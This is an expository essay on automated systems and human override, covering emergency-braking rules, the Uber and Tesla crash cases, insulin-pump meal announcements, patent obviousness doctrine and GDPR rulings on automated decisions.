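Regulation 152 has been in force since January 2020. The EU has required emergency braking for vehicles ahead in all new cars since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. The American dates are less settled. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its emergency braking rule, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. Carmakers petitioned for changes, but NHTSA left the rule largely unchanged that November. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives the deadlines as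 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones. A carmakers' association sued in January 2025, but the court paused the case while the government reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline still applies until NHTSA adopts the change.

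The agency had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' association says that cars built to meet it would brake unpredictably and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The association has an interest in a weaker rule, but its objection is reasonable. A car that must avoid a crash at 62 mph has to start braking while the obstacle is far away, when its sensors are more likely to be wrong and the driver may already be planning to steer around it.

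### The Tempe crash

Uber dealt with false alarms in its self-driving system by delaying braking. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that the company was using to test the system in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published its findings in November 2019.

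The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It first identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left.

Uber had programmed the system to hold back hard braking for one second at this point, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The developers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took hold of the steering wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

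Braking hard as soon as the system identified the emergency would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have reduced the impact speed to well below 39 mph. Uber had designed the system to only sound an alert and slow the car gently if it calculated that hard braking couldn't prevent a collision.

The classification came from learned models, while the one-second delay was a hand-written rule that overrode the system's output in every emergency, including real ones. Light braking during that second would have been a better compromise, since it would have slowed the car in a real emergency and only jolted the passengers in a false alarm.

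Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their commands might conflict. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The exact figures call for some caution because Volvo was testing its own product, but the margin is large.

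The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators contributed. Uber's design relied on the operator to respond in the kind of emergency that Volvo had installed automatic braking to handle. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and found a way to leave Volvo's braking on while its own system was driving.

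### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined automatic steering with a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. It limited the speed to 45 mph on this rural road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. This overrode the cruise control while the automatic steering kept working.

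The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains how this override worked. Pressing the accelerator suspended the cruise control's speed limit but left the steering on, and the cruise control would resume when McGee lifted his foot. He never pressed the pedal more than 20 per cent, so Autopilot stayed engaged. After six seconds of override, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

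McGee received this message about a minute before the crash. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. Autopilot gave him no other alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when it shut off without indicating a cause. At 62 mph, the car travels about 46 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs to stop if the driver brakes hard immediately. McGee ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

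The two sides agreed that the pedal had suspended the speed limit, but not whether it had also disabled automatic emergency braking. In a statement to NPR (2025), Tesla said McGee was "overriding the car's system" and the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. After the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car at the time would have stopped while its driver was telling it to "go". It said manufacturers at the time designed emergency braking only to prevent a car from hitting the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms.

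The car had detected the Tahoe, a pedestrian and the end of the road. Tesla said these detections came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not control the car. That explains why the car did nothing, but the problem was evidently not a failure to detect these objects.

The plaintiffs, Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, argued that the car should have braked even though McGee was pressing the accelerator. They also argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads, because its manual said that automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads. Finally, they argued that Autopilot did too little to keep McGee's attention on the road. It had locked him out 23 times in three months for inattentive driving, but he could restore it by parking briefly and setting off again. This took him 2.5 minutes on average. Tesla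 later introduced week-long suspensions.

The argument about braking was probably the weakest, since the plaintiffs' own engineering expert acknowledged that he had never concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. The partial override is harder to defend. McGee had suspended the speed control with his foot, but the car kept steering, which made it easier for him to look away and could encourage automation bias. Ending the steering abruptly would also have been dangerous. A loud, repeated warning that he now had to do all the braking would have been safer than a single message on a screen.

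Tesla can reply that McGee knew it was his job to stop at the sign, and that he had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. He admitted that he would have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road. Those are strong reasons to blame him, and on 1 August 2025 the jury assigned him 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, of which just over $42 million was its share of the compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. The verdict doesn't establish that a car must brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, because the jury could choose from several theories of defect, as well as a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers.

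In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the award, according to the latest report, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

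### Insulin pumps that expect to be told

Most automated insulin systems depend on regular input from the user, unlike an automatic brake, which is supposed to work without the driver's help. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and a controller adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump.

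Insulin from a pump can take an hour or more to reach its full effect, while a meal starts to raise glucose within minutes. A controller that waits for the rise will always dose too late. Most systems therefore ask users to announce a meal before eating, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, so that the pump can give a dose straight away. The controller was designed to use this self-report, so the announcement isn't an override.

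Other manual inputs can make the user and the controller treat the same rise in glucose twice:

| User's action | What the controller does | Risk of a double dose |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a meal before eating | Gives the meal dose and counts it in later decisions | Low if the estimate is about right |
| Takes an extra dose through the pump | Counts it and can give less afterwards | Moderate |
| Announces a meal long after eating | May give the full meal dose on top of insulin it has already added | High |
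| Injects insulin with a pen | Has no record of the injection and keeps adding insulin | High |

Suppose a meal needs 6 units of insulin and the user forgets to announce it. Over the next hour, the controller responds to her rising glucose with 2.5 extra units. If she then announces the meal and receives all 6 units, she has 2.5 too many. If each unit lowers her glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, the surplus will lower it by about 6, when her target is only about 6. The controller can't remove insulin already in her body, and withholding her background insulin of 0.8 units an hour would take about three hours to make up the difference. She should have taken no more than 3.5 units, or left the controller to deal with the rise.

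Forgetting to announce a meal is usually less dangerous than trying to make up for it later. In 2023, Boughton and colleagues reported a trial in which 26 adults with poorly controlled type 1 diabetes used a system that needed no meal announcements. Their glucose was in the target range 50 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they used an ordinary pump and a glucose sensor, and they spent no more time with low glucose. But doctors usually recommend 70 per cent, so the controller only partly compensated for the missing information.

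Rough announcements work much better than none. Also in 2023, Petrovski and colleagues compared two ways of announcing meals in 34 adolescents who used the same automated system. Those who counted carbohydrates precisely were in range 80.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for those who chose from preset meal sizes. The difference is about an hour and a half a day, and some teenagers might gladly accept that to avoid counting. The two trials enrolled very different patients, so the gap between 50 and 73.5 per cent doesn't measure the value of an announcement.

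Only some of these controllers are learned models. Tandem's Control-IQ mostly applies fixed rules to settings that the user and her doctor enter. Omnipod 5 also has a fixed structure, but part of it is learned, because it re-estimates the user's daily insulin needs from her recent history. More of the iLet is learned. It starts from the user's body weight and adapts its doses to her glucose readings, and she describes each meal only as usual, larger, or smaller for that time of day.

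This adaptation makes false meal announcements riskier. Some people announce food they don't intend to eat because they want more insulin than the controller is giving them. If the controller follows fixed rules, the main risk is an overdose that day. If it adapts its meal doses, the false announcement also becomes training data, and the next real meal may get the wrong dose.

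## The patent-law test of whether a change defeats a system's purpose

Patent lawyers also argue about whether a manual input would defeat the purpose of an automatic system. If a change would have defeated an earlier system's purpose, engineers probably had no reason to make it, so someone who later tries to patent the changed version is more likely to deserve the patent.

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. The numbered sentences at its end, called claims, define what it covers. Officials and judges test each claim against the prior art, meaning earlier inventions and publications. Even if nobody had built exactly the same thing before, a claim fails under US law if a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found its differences from the prior art obvious before the filing date. This person is a legal fiction, imagined as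 a competent engineer who knows the published work and has ordinary creativity.

Most inventions combine known parts, and a challenger who has the patent in front of her can often find each part in an earlier document. So she must also show a motivation to combine, meaning a reason an engineer who had never seen the patent would have put the parts together. If one document describes a kettle and another a thermostat, she could argue that engineers wanted a kettle that wouldn't boil dry. The engineer must also have had reasonable grounds to expect the combination to work.

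The US patent office (USPTO) gives its examiners a list of possible reasons for a change, including a suggestion in the prior art, the use of a known technique to improve a similar device, and market forces. Such a reason became easier to establish in 2007, when the Supreme Court decided *KSR v. Teleflex*. According to USPTO guidance, that decision overruled earlier cases to the extent that they required evidence of an express reason for the change.

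Suppose a challenger argues that engineers would have modified an earlier automatic system to let the user enter the information by hand. The patent's owner may reply that this change would defeat the earlier system's purpose. IPWatchdog's *Destroying the Intended Purpose of a Reference* (2026) calls this defence "frustration of purpose".

### An upside-down filter

The defence draws heavily on a case about a blood filter. Lucas Gordon and Karl Sutherland applied for a patent on a device that removes clots and debris from blood during surgery. Blood entered and left at the bottom so that gas bubbles could rise and escape through a vent at the top. The patent office rejected the application because of one earlier patent, which an inventor named French obtained in 1916 for a device that strains dirt and water out of gasoline.

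French's strainer had its inlet and outlet at the top. The office's appeal board reasoned that anyone could turn it upside down, so that both openings were at the bottom and the drain valve served as the gas vent. Judge Miller (1984), in *In Re Lucas S. Gordon and Karl M. Sutherland*, rejected this reasoning for the Federal Circuit. The strainer relied partly on gravity to separate out water and dirt, which are heavier than gasoline and sink into a pocket at the bottom. Miller concluded that the strainer would be "inoperable for its intended purpose" upside down, because it would trap gasoline in the pocket and let water run out of the outlet, while dirt gradually clogged the screen.

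Miller said that French's patent gave engineers no reason to turn the strainer over, and in effect contained a warning against doing so. He did not say that they were unable to do it. The board had relied on no other document, so its argument failed without a reason in French's patent.

*In re Ratti*, a 1959 decision of the Federal Circuit's predecessor, supplies a related rule about how a device works. The case concerned oil seals, which stop oil from leaking around a shaft. The earlier seal depended on a stiff metal casing to hold it in place, while Ratti's used springy metal fingers. The court held that the proposed combination was not obvious because it would require engineers to redesign the earlier seal substantially and change its basic operating principle.

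A change can satisfy the rule about a system's purpose and still break the *Ratti* rule about its principle of operation. Replacing the spring in a wind-up watch with a battery and a quartz crystal changes its principle of operation, but the watch still tells the time. This matters for learned models because asking a person always works on a different principle from inferring the answer from data. If *Ratti* were applied strictly, a patent owner could use it against almost any argument that engineers would have replaced a model with a person, even if the person did the job equally well.

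Courts have continued to consider an earlier device's operating principle and its purpose. Mondaq's *A Mix Up on Appeal* discusses *Plas-Pak v. Sulzer*, a 2015 case about paint-mixing equipment, as a reminder that either can be important. But *Gordon* and *Ratti* were decided before *KSR*, when a challenger had to find her reason for changing an earlier device in the prior art itself. It was natural then to ask what the earlier inventor was trying to do. Now that a challenger can rely on market demand or an engineer's common sense, it is less clear why the earlier inventor's aims should limit anyone.

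### Losing a function or making it worse

Later decisions distinguish changes that destroy a function from changes that only impede it. In *Cook v. Boston Scientific*, the challenger proposed a change to biopsy forceps that would have left them unable to identify and cut out tissue. The Federal Circuit agreed with the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the patent office's tribunal, that the combination was not obvious. According to IPWatchdog, the court thought the case for the patent was especially strong where the prior art undermines the challenger's reason for combining it.

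The court reached the opposite result in *Allied Erecting v. Genesis*. The earlier device was a demolition tool with jaws that workers could change quickly. The challenger's modification would have made the jaws harder to change but let them move farther. The court accepted that an engineer could sensibly make this trade-off, because improvements usually have drawbacks and engineers weigh one against the other.

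The distinction between destroying a function and impeding it helps in clear cases, but the result depends on how one describes the function. Permanently fixing the demolition tool's jaws would destroy its function if that function is changing jaws quickly, but would only impede it if the function is knocking down buildings. Similarly, replacing a sensor with a questionnaire destroys automatic measurement but may only impede record-keeping. A patent owner will naturally describe the earlier system's purpose narrowly, so that the change destroys it, and a challenger will describe it broadly. Neither description is wrong, so a court needs some way to decide which purpose counts.

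### *In re Netlist*

The Federal Circuit issued a precedential decision about computer memory on 13 November 2026. Netlist owned two patents on memory modules, the boards of chips that hold a computer's working data. Manufacturers arrange the chips in groups called ranks. Under the standards of JEDEC, an industry body, a computer selects a rank with a "chip-select" signal. A rival architecture from Rambus does not use chip-select signals and instead gives each device its own identifier.

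Two chipmakers challenged Netlist's patents using two documents. The first, an earlier patent known as Perego, described a module with a buffer, which manages the traffic between the memory chips and the rest of the computer. Perego's module was for Rambus systems and had no chip-select signals. The second document, a JEDEC specification, described those signals. Netlist admitted that the two documents together contained everything in its claims, but argued that no engineer would have combined them because Perego's module would then no longer work in a Rambus system and would lose its backward compatibility.

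The Board found that engineers did have reasons to combine them. Legal 500's *In Re Netlist* (2026) lists three: Perego contained signs that its design could suit JEDEC standards, it emphasised flexibility between different kinds of module, and JEDEC modules dominated the market.

Judge Timothy Dyk, writing for the Federal Circuit, upheld the Board's decision. According to WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2026), he wrote that Netlist had misunderstood the law. The test is whether an engineer would have combined the earlier teachings to achieve the *claimed* invention. Netlist's claims were about modules that work in a JEDEC system, so it didn't matter that the combination would fail in a Rambus one. Dyk drew on *Axonics v. Medtronic* (2023), under which a combination need not meet the earlier device's requirements if the new claims don't include them.

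This is a sensible account of how engineers behave. A boatbuilder may want a tractor's engine even though removing it ruins the tractor.

The court did not make the earlier device's purpose irrelevant in every case, however. It identified two situations in which defeating that purpose can defeat the challenger's argument:

| When the earlier purpose matters | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger's reason for the change comes from the earlier device's own functionality | A document would hardly prompt engineers to defeat what it recommends | *Gordon*, where turning the strainer over stopped it from straining |
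| The earlier device and the new claims share the purpose | An engineer pursuing the claimed invention would not want to lose it | *Polaris v. Arctic Cat*, where moving a fuel tank made a vehicle less stable |

In *Polaris*, one earlier document described an all-terrain vehicle with a low centre of gravity, and another described a vehicle with a fuel tank under the seat. Everyone agreed that combining the designs would raise the centre of gravity. The claimed vehicle was also meant to have a low centre of gravity, so the court rejected the Board's finding that engineers would have combined them. Legal 500 reports that Dyk grouped two other cases with *Polaris*, including *Medtronic v. Teleflex*, where the combination would have left an earlier device completely unable to do its stated job. National Law Review says that case shows that an earlier purpose can be useful evidence but isn't decisive.

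Netlist fitted neither situation. The Board did take part of its reason from Perego, since it relied on Perego's interest in flexibility. But adding chip-select signals defeated compatibility with Rambus, not flexibility, and the challengers had never used compatibility as a reason. National Law Review's *Prior Art's Intended Purpose Doesn't Control Motivation-to-Combine Analysis* states the rule that the change has to defeat the same functionality that supplies the motivation. A patent owner therefore can't win merely by showing that the challenger's reason for the change came from the document describing the device it would ruin.

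The decision also changes how much it matters whether a modification destroys a function or only impedes it. An IPWatchdog article in May 2026 advised both sides to concentrate on that distinction. Since November, an owner first has to show that the lost function is connected to the challenger's reason or to the new claims. If it is connected to neither, even destroying the function completely may not help the owner.

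It is less clear how *Ratti* fits, because the published summaries of Dyk's opinion describe how he reconciled the cases about purpose, but not those about operating principles. The same reasoning seems to apply, since an engineer who wants the claimed invention has no more reason to keep the earlier device's way of working than to keep its purpose. But *Ratti* also depended on the amount of redesign, which can still matter because an engineer is less likely to attempt a change that means rebuilding everything.

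A patent owner can fairly object that the rule lets a challenger choose which reason for the change to argue. If the challenger relies on market demand, she can avoid the earlier inventor's purpose, and somebody can usually find a market for a cheaper or more compatible product. But the challenger has to prove her reason, which protects the owner. In *In re Netlist* the challenger had documents and market evidence, but earlier that year the court had considered another Netlist patent for which the challenger's reason was much weaker.

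### *Micron v. Netlist*

Micron, a memory manufacturer, had challenged the other patent using different parts of a single patent application, known as Halbert. One of Netlist's claims covered a module in which each rank receives a chip-select signal that is either active or non-active, so that the module can use one rank while another stays idle. Halbert's Figure 2 showed an older module with chip-select signals, and its Figure 4 showed a new module without them. Micron argued that engineers would have added the signals from Figure 2 to the module in Figure 4.

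The module in Figure 4 ran its two ranks at the same time to move more data. Each rank transferred one piece of data per clock cycle, so the module could pass on two. If only one rank worked at a time, the module could pass on only one and would lose the speed gain Halbert had designed it for.

The Board found that Micron hadn't explained why engineers would accept this loss. Judge Reyna upheld the Board in *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Netlist, Inc* on 20 February 2026. Micron had argued that Figure 4 was "just another design" for the kind of module in Figure 2, but that shows only that engineers could have combined the two, and the law requires a reason why they would have. Micron also pointed to a statement in Halbert suggesting that ranks need not always run together. This did not persuade the court, because Micron had based its argument on Figure 4, where the ranks do run together.

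Micron had also offered a less destructive version, in which engineers could have sent the chip-select signals to a switch that chose which rank's data to pass on, instead of to the ranks. But Netlist's claim required the ranks to receive the signals, so this version did not match the claim. The version that did match reduced speed. Challengers who propose replacing a model with a person can face the same problem, since the less destructive option of keeping the model and adding the person may not be what the patent claims.

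The two Netlist decisions are hard to reconcile if one looks only at what each change would have destroyed. Halbert gained speed by running ranks together, and Netlist's claim required a module that could keep one rank idle, so the claim can hardly have shared that purpose. Under the reasoning of *In re Netlist*, the loss of speed might then seem irrelevant.

The source of the challenger's reason for the change probably explains the difference. Micron relied almost entirely on Halbert, and an engineer following Halbert would have wanted to keep the speed. The chipmakers in *In re Netlist* had evidence of a dominant industry standard that gave engineers a reason to change Perego's module, whatever happened to its Rambus features. In both cases, the court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Board's factual findings, so a different Board might have reached different results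 under the same law. The February decision is also nonprecedential, and it does not establish a rule that engineers never sacrifice performance. Micron might have done better with evidence that engineers wanted, say, lower power consumption more than speed.

Lidgett (2026) reports in *Fed. Circ. Upholds PTAB's Ax Of Netlist Patent Claims* that the November rulings came after Netlist reached multimillion-dollar settlements with Micron and Samsung. The new rule will therefore probably matter more to other patent owners than to the companies that argued over it.

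### Cases about learned models and manual input

Courts have heard more cases about adding automation than about removing it. *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, a 2025 decision reproduced on FindLaw, concerns smartwatches that check for irregular heartbeats. In AliveCor's system, a light sensor follows the wearer's pulse. If something looks wrong, software prompts her to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity. Some patent claims added machine learning to detect the irregularity, and others required the ECG to confirm it.

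Apple argued that all of this was obvious. An earlier application, Shmueli, described a wrist device that monitored the pulse, asked for an ECG after an irregular reading, and could then compare the two signals and adjust its own detection settings. Other publications described learned models for heart data, including one that combined up to 114 features to reduce false alarms in intensive care. The Board agreed with Apple, and the Federal Circuit upheld its decision. AliveCor had tried to limit the publications to their particular uses of machine learning. The court answered that engineers can learn from a document's other uses as well as its main one. This is consistent with the later reasoning in *In re Netlist*.

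*AliveCor* thus concerns a learned model that engineers would have added to an existing system for accuracy, with a person supplementing the model. The wearer has to cooperate to record an ECG, but the device takes a measurement and doesn't ask for her opinion. The decision does not show that it would have been equally obvious to remove the model and ask the wearer whether her heartbeat felt irregular. A challenger would need some reason other than accuracy for removing it.

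The court decided *Orange v. Autel* on obviousness, although one of the patent's claims mentions manual input. Orange's patent covers replacing a broken tyre-pressure sensor. The new sensor must carry the old one's identification, which a portable device can read from the old sensor by radio or a mechanic can type into the device. A jury upheld the patent and awarded Orange more than $6.6 million. Judge Dyk (2026), in *Orange Electronic Co. Ltd. v. Autel Intelligent Technology Corp., Ltd*, reversed the finding that the claims were not obvious, because two earlier applications together described everything in them, including manual entry at a computer.

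The court did not hold that replacing an automatic reading with a typed one is obvious, and it did not address whether manual entry would defeat a system's purpose. The claim lists typing and radio as alternatives, and Orange's argument about motivation was too undeveloped for the court to consider. The system also contains no learned model.

In *EcoFactor v. Google*, the earlier system learned from people's manual changes, and in *Nielsen v. TVision*, the challenger proposed automating what viewers had done by hand. None of these four decisions involves replacing a learned model with a person's answer. An invented example can show how the test would apply to such a change.

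### A sleep classifier and a button

In this invented example, an earlier patent describes a wristband that measures movement and pulse. A learned model classifies each minute as sleep or waking, and the patent lists this automatic detection as an advantage because people forget to fill in sleep diaries. An older article describes an electronic diary with a button that people press when they turn off the light and again when they get up. A company then patents a wristband that has a button in place of the classifier and stores the times of the presses as a sleep record. A competitor challenges the patent, arguing that engineers would have combined the earlier band with the diary's button.

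The company replies that removing the classifier defeats the earlier band's purpose. That is true, since the band no longer detects anything. But whether this saves the company's patent depends on why the competitor made the change.

| Competitor's reason | Likely effect of the company's reply |
|---|---|
| Engineers wanted a cheap band with a long battery life that still kept a sleep record | Weak, because this reason doesn't depend on automatic detection |
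| Engineers wanted to build on the automatic detection that the earlier patent praises | Strong, because the button removes what they were supposed to be building on |
| Engineers wanted wearers to be able to correct the classifier's mistakes | Beside the point, because the classifier would stay, and the claim covers a band without one |

If the reason is merely to have a sleep record, the case resembles *In re Netlist*. The competitor would still need evidence of that reason, such as market research showing demand for cheaper bands. If the reason is automatic detection, the case resembles *Gordon*. An engineer who followed the earlier patent's recommendations would not have removed the classifier. If the reason is to let wearers correct the classifier, the competitor faces Micron's difficulty, because the sensible modification is not the one in the claim.

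The company could also argue that its band shares the earlier band's purpose. It can't easily say that the shared purpose is automatic detection, because its own invention gives that up. Most people who patent a way of replacing a model with a person will face the same problem, because their inventions may share the earlier system's wider aim but not its aim of doing without people.

A wider aim might be accuracy. Suppose a wearer turns off the light at 11 p.m., takes 25 minutes to fall asleep, lies awake for 40 minutes in the night and gets up at 7 a.m. The button records 8 hours, although she slept only 6 hours and 55 minutes. If both patents are about measuring time asleep, the company can argue that the button defeats a shared purpose, although this raises the question of why it patented one. If its patent is only about bedtimes and rising times, the missing 65 minutes don't matter. The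 words "sleep record" could mean either, so much of the lawyers' argument would be about what the claimed record is for.

Even if the competitor proves a good reason for the change, she may still lose, because a court must also consider evidence from the market, such as whether rivals copied the invention. On 5 November 2026, in *Google v. DDC*, the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a virtual-reality viewer for smartphones even though the Board had found that engineers had a reason to combine the earlier devices. WilmerHale reports that Google had copied the viewer and that one of its engineers had written "That button is genius" about a prototype.

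### Obvious changes and bad ones

A finding that a change was obvious means only that nobody may patent it. The court does not ask whether the change is safe, or whether users of the earlier system should adopt it. If the competitor wins, every manufacturer will be free to sell a sleep band with a button. A clinic that uses such a band to look for insomnia will still record 8 hours for the woman who slept less than 7, and may send her home without treatment.

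Patent judges ask what an engineer would have thought before the filing date, whereas a clinic has to ask what it needs the band to do for its own patients now. Judges learn the earlier device's purpose mainly from documents. The clinic's purpose may not appear in any patent, but the clinic can test whether the button serves that purpose by comparing the two bands on the same people.

A change that defeats an earlier system's purpose can still be very useful in a different system. Turning French's strainer upside down would have ruined it for gasoline, but having the openings at the bottom helped Gordon and Sutherland's filter remove gas bubbles from blood.

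## Laws that require a person with real power to override

Patent judges ask whether adding a person to an automatic system would have defeated its purpose, but several laws on lending, employment and health insurance make a person's power to override the output one of the limits the system must respect. Under these laws, a company can defeat the system's purpose by leaving that person out or by employing someone who has no real say, much as ICE kept supervisors who released almost nobody before *Velesaca v. Decker*.

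The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

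A company might try to use the word "solely" to avoid the law by having an employee approve every output and then arguing that a person made the decision. In 2023, two European courts made that argument much harder to win.

### A credit score that counted as the decision

The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that uses statistical methods to predict whether people will repay loans. According to *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

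The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

| Condition in Article 22 | How the CJEU applied it to the score |
|---|---|
| There is a decision | The concept is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability |
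| It rests solely on automated processing | SCHUFA produced the score automatically |
| It has legal or similarly significant effects | Banks drew "strongly" on the score, and a low one led to refusal in almost all cases |

The score itself therefore counted as a decision, even though it was a bank, not SCHUFA, that dealt with the applicant. The CJEU considered the banks' reliance on the score under the third condition, which concerns effects, but that reliance also supports treating the score as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, found it less clear that a score meets the first condition, and noted that much depended on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do.

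The CJEU's practical reason was that a narrower reading would leave OQ unable to get information she had a right to. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know.

A banker's power to ignore the score thus matters little if she almost never uses it. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score determines the decisions. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, staff consider little besides the score. At the second, loan officers read each applicant's payslips and debts, and would have refused 95 of the 100 without any score. The score determines the outcome at the first bank but changes only about two decisions at the second. A court could tell the two banks apart if loan officers recorded a provisional decision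 on a sample of applications before they saw the score. The CJEU didn't need to examine this, because it took the facts from the Wiesbaden court.

The test also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its customers behave. If banks began weighing the score against other evidence, the same calculation might no longer count as an automated decision. The ruling does not ban credit scoring. Michalsons, a law firm, says the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exception allows it. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its calculation.

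### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber permanently closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Unlike SCHUFA, which had no reviewer of its own, Uber said it had people review every case. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the company said that software looked for signs of fraud, a specialised team investigated each one, and two members of that team had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021, the district court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention".

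On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), a summary by an organisation that tracks labour conditions, reports that Uber had not shown that its team's work in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had called its decisions final, with no possibility of reactivation.

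The district court had accepted a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure could change an outcome. The rule that two people must agree lets either of them save a driver's account, but if both look at the same fraud signal and follow the same protocol, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. If the software flags a driver for taking needless detours, he might be able to show that the road was closed, but neither reviewer would learn this without asking him.

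The drivers were seeking information, but the appeal court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the court's three rulings about Uber and a rival firm, Ola. Drivers who have that right can learn which factors counted and roughly how much. But a company that adds a genuine reviewer escapes both the ban and the duty to explain, even if the model still largely determines the decision. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since closed part of this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a person makes using a model's output.

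WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that the district court found Uber in breach of the order and put the penalty so far at €584,000 (146 days at €4,000 a day).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and when it blocked drivers temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. A temporary block can be a significant decision because the driver loses his income at once, and a careful review a week later doesn't undo that loss.

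Uber disputes these findings. In CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, the company says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. It also says that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber planned to appeal, so a court may still see the facts differently. The fine covers events from 2018 to 2022, and the authority based the amount on Uber's turnover.

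The Dutch authority has also been trying to define in advance what counts as real review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes a March 2025 draft that requires reviewers to have genuine power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it. The second requirement is more demanding, because a company can meet the first by adding a line to a job description. In April 2026, the authority consulted on a second draft, about the right to an explanation.

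### Britain's wording

Britain put a similar idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

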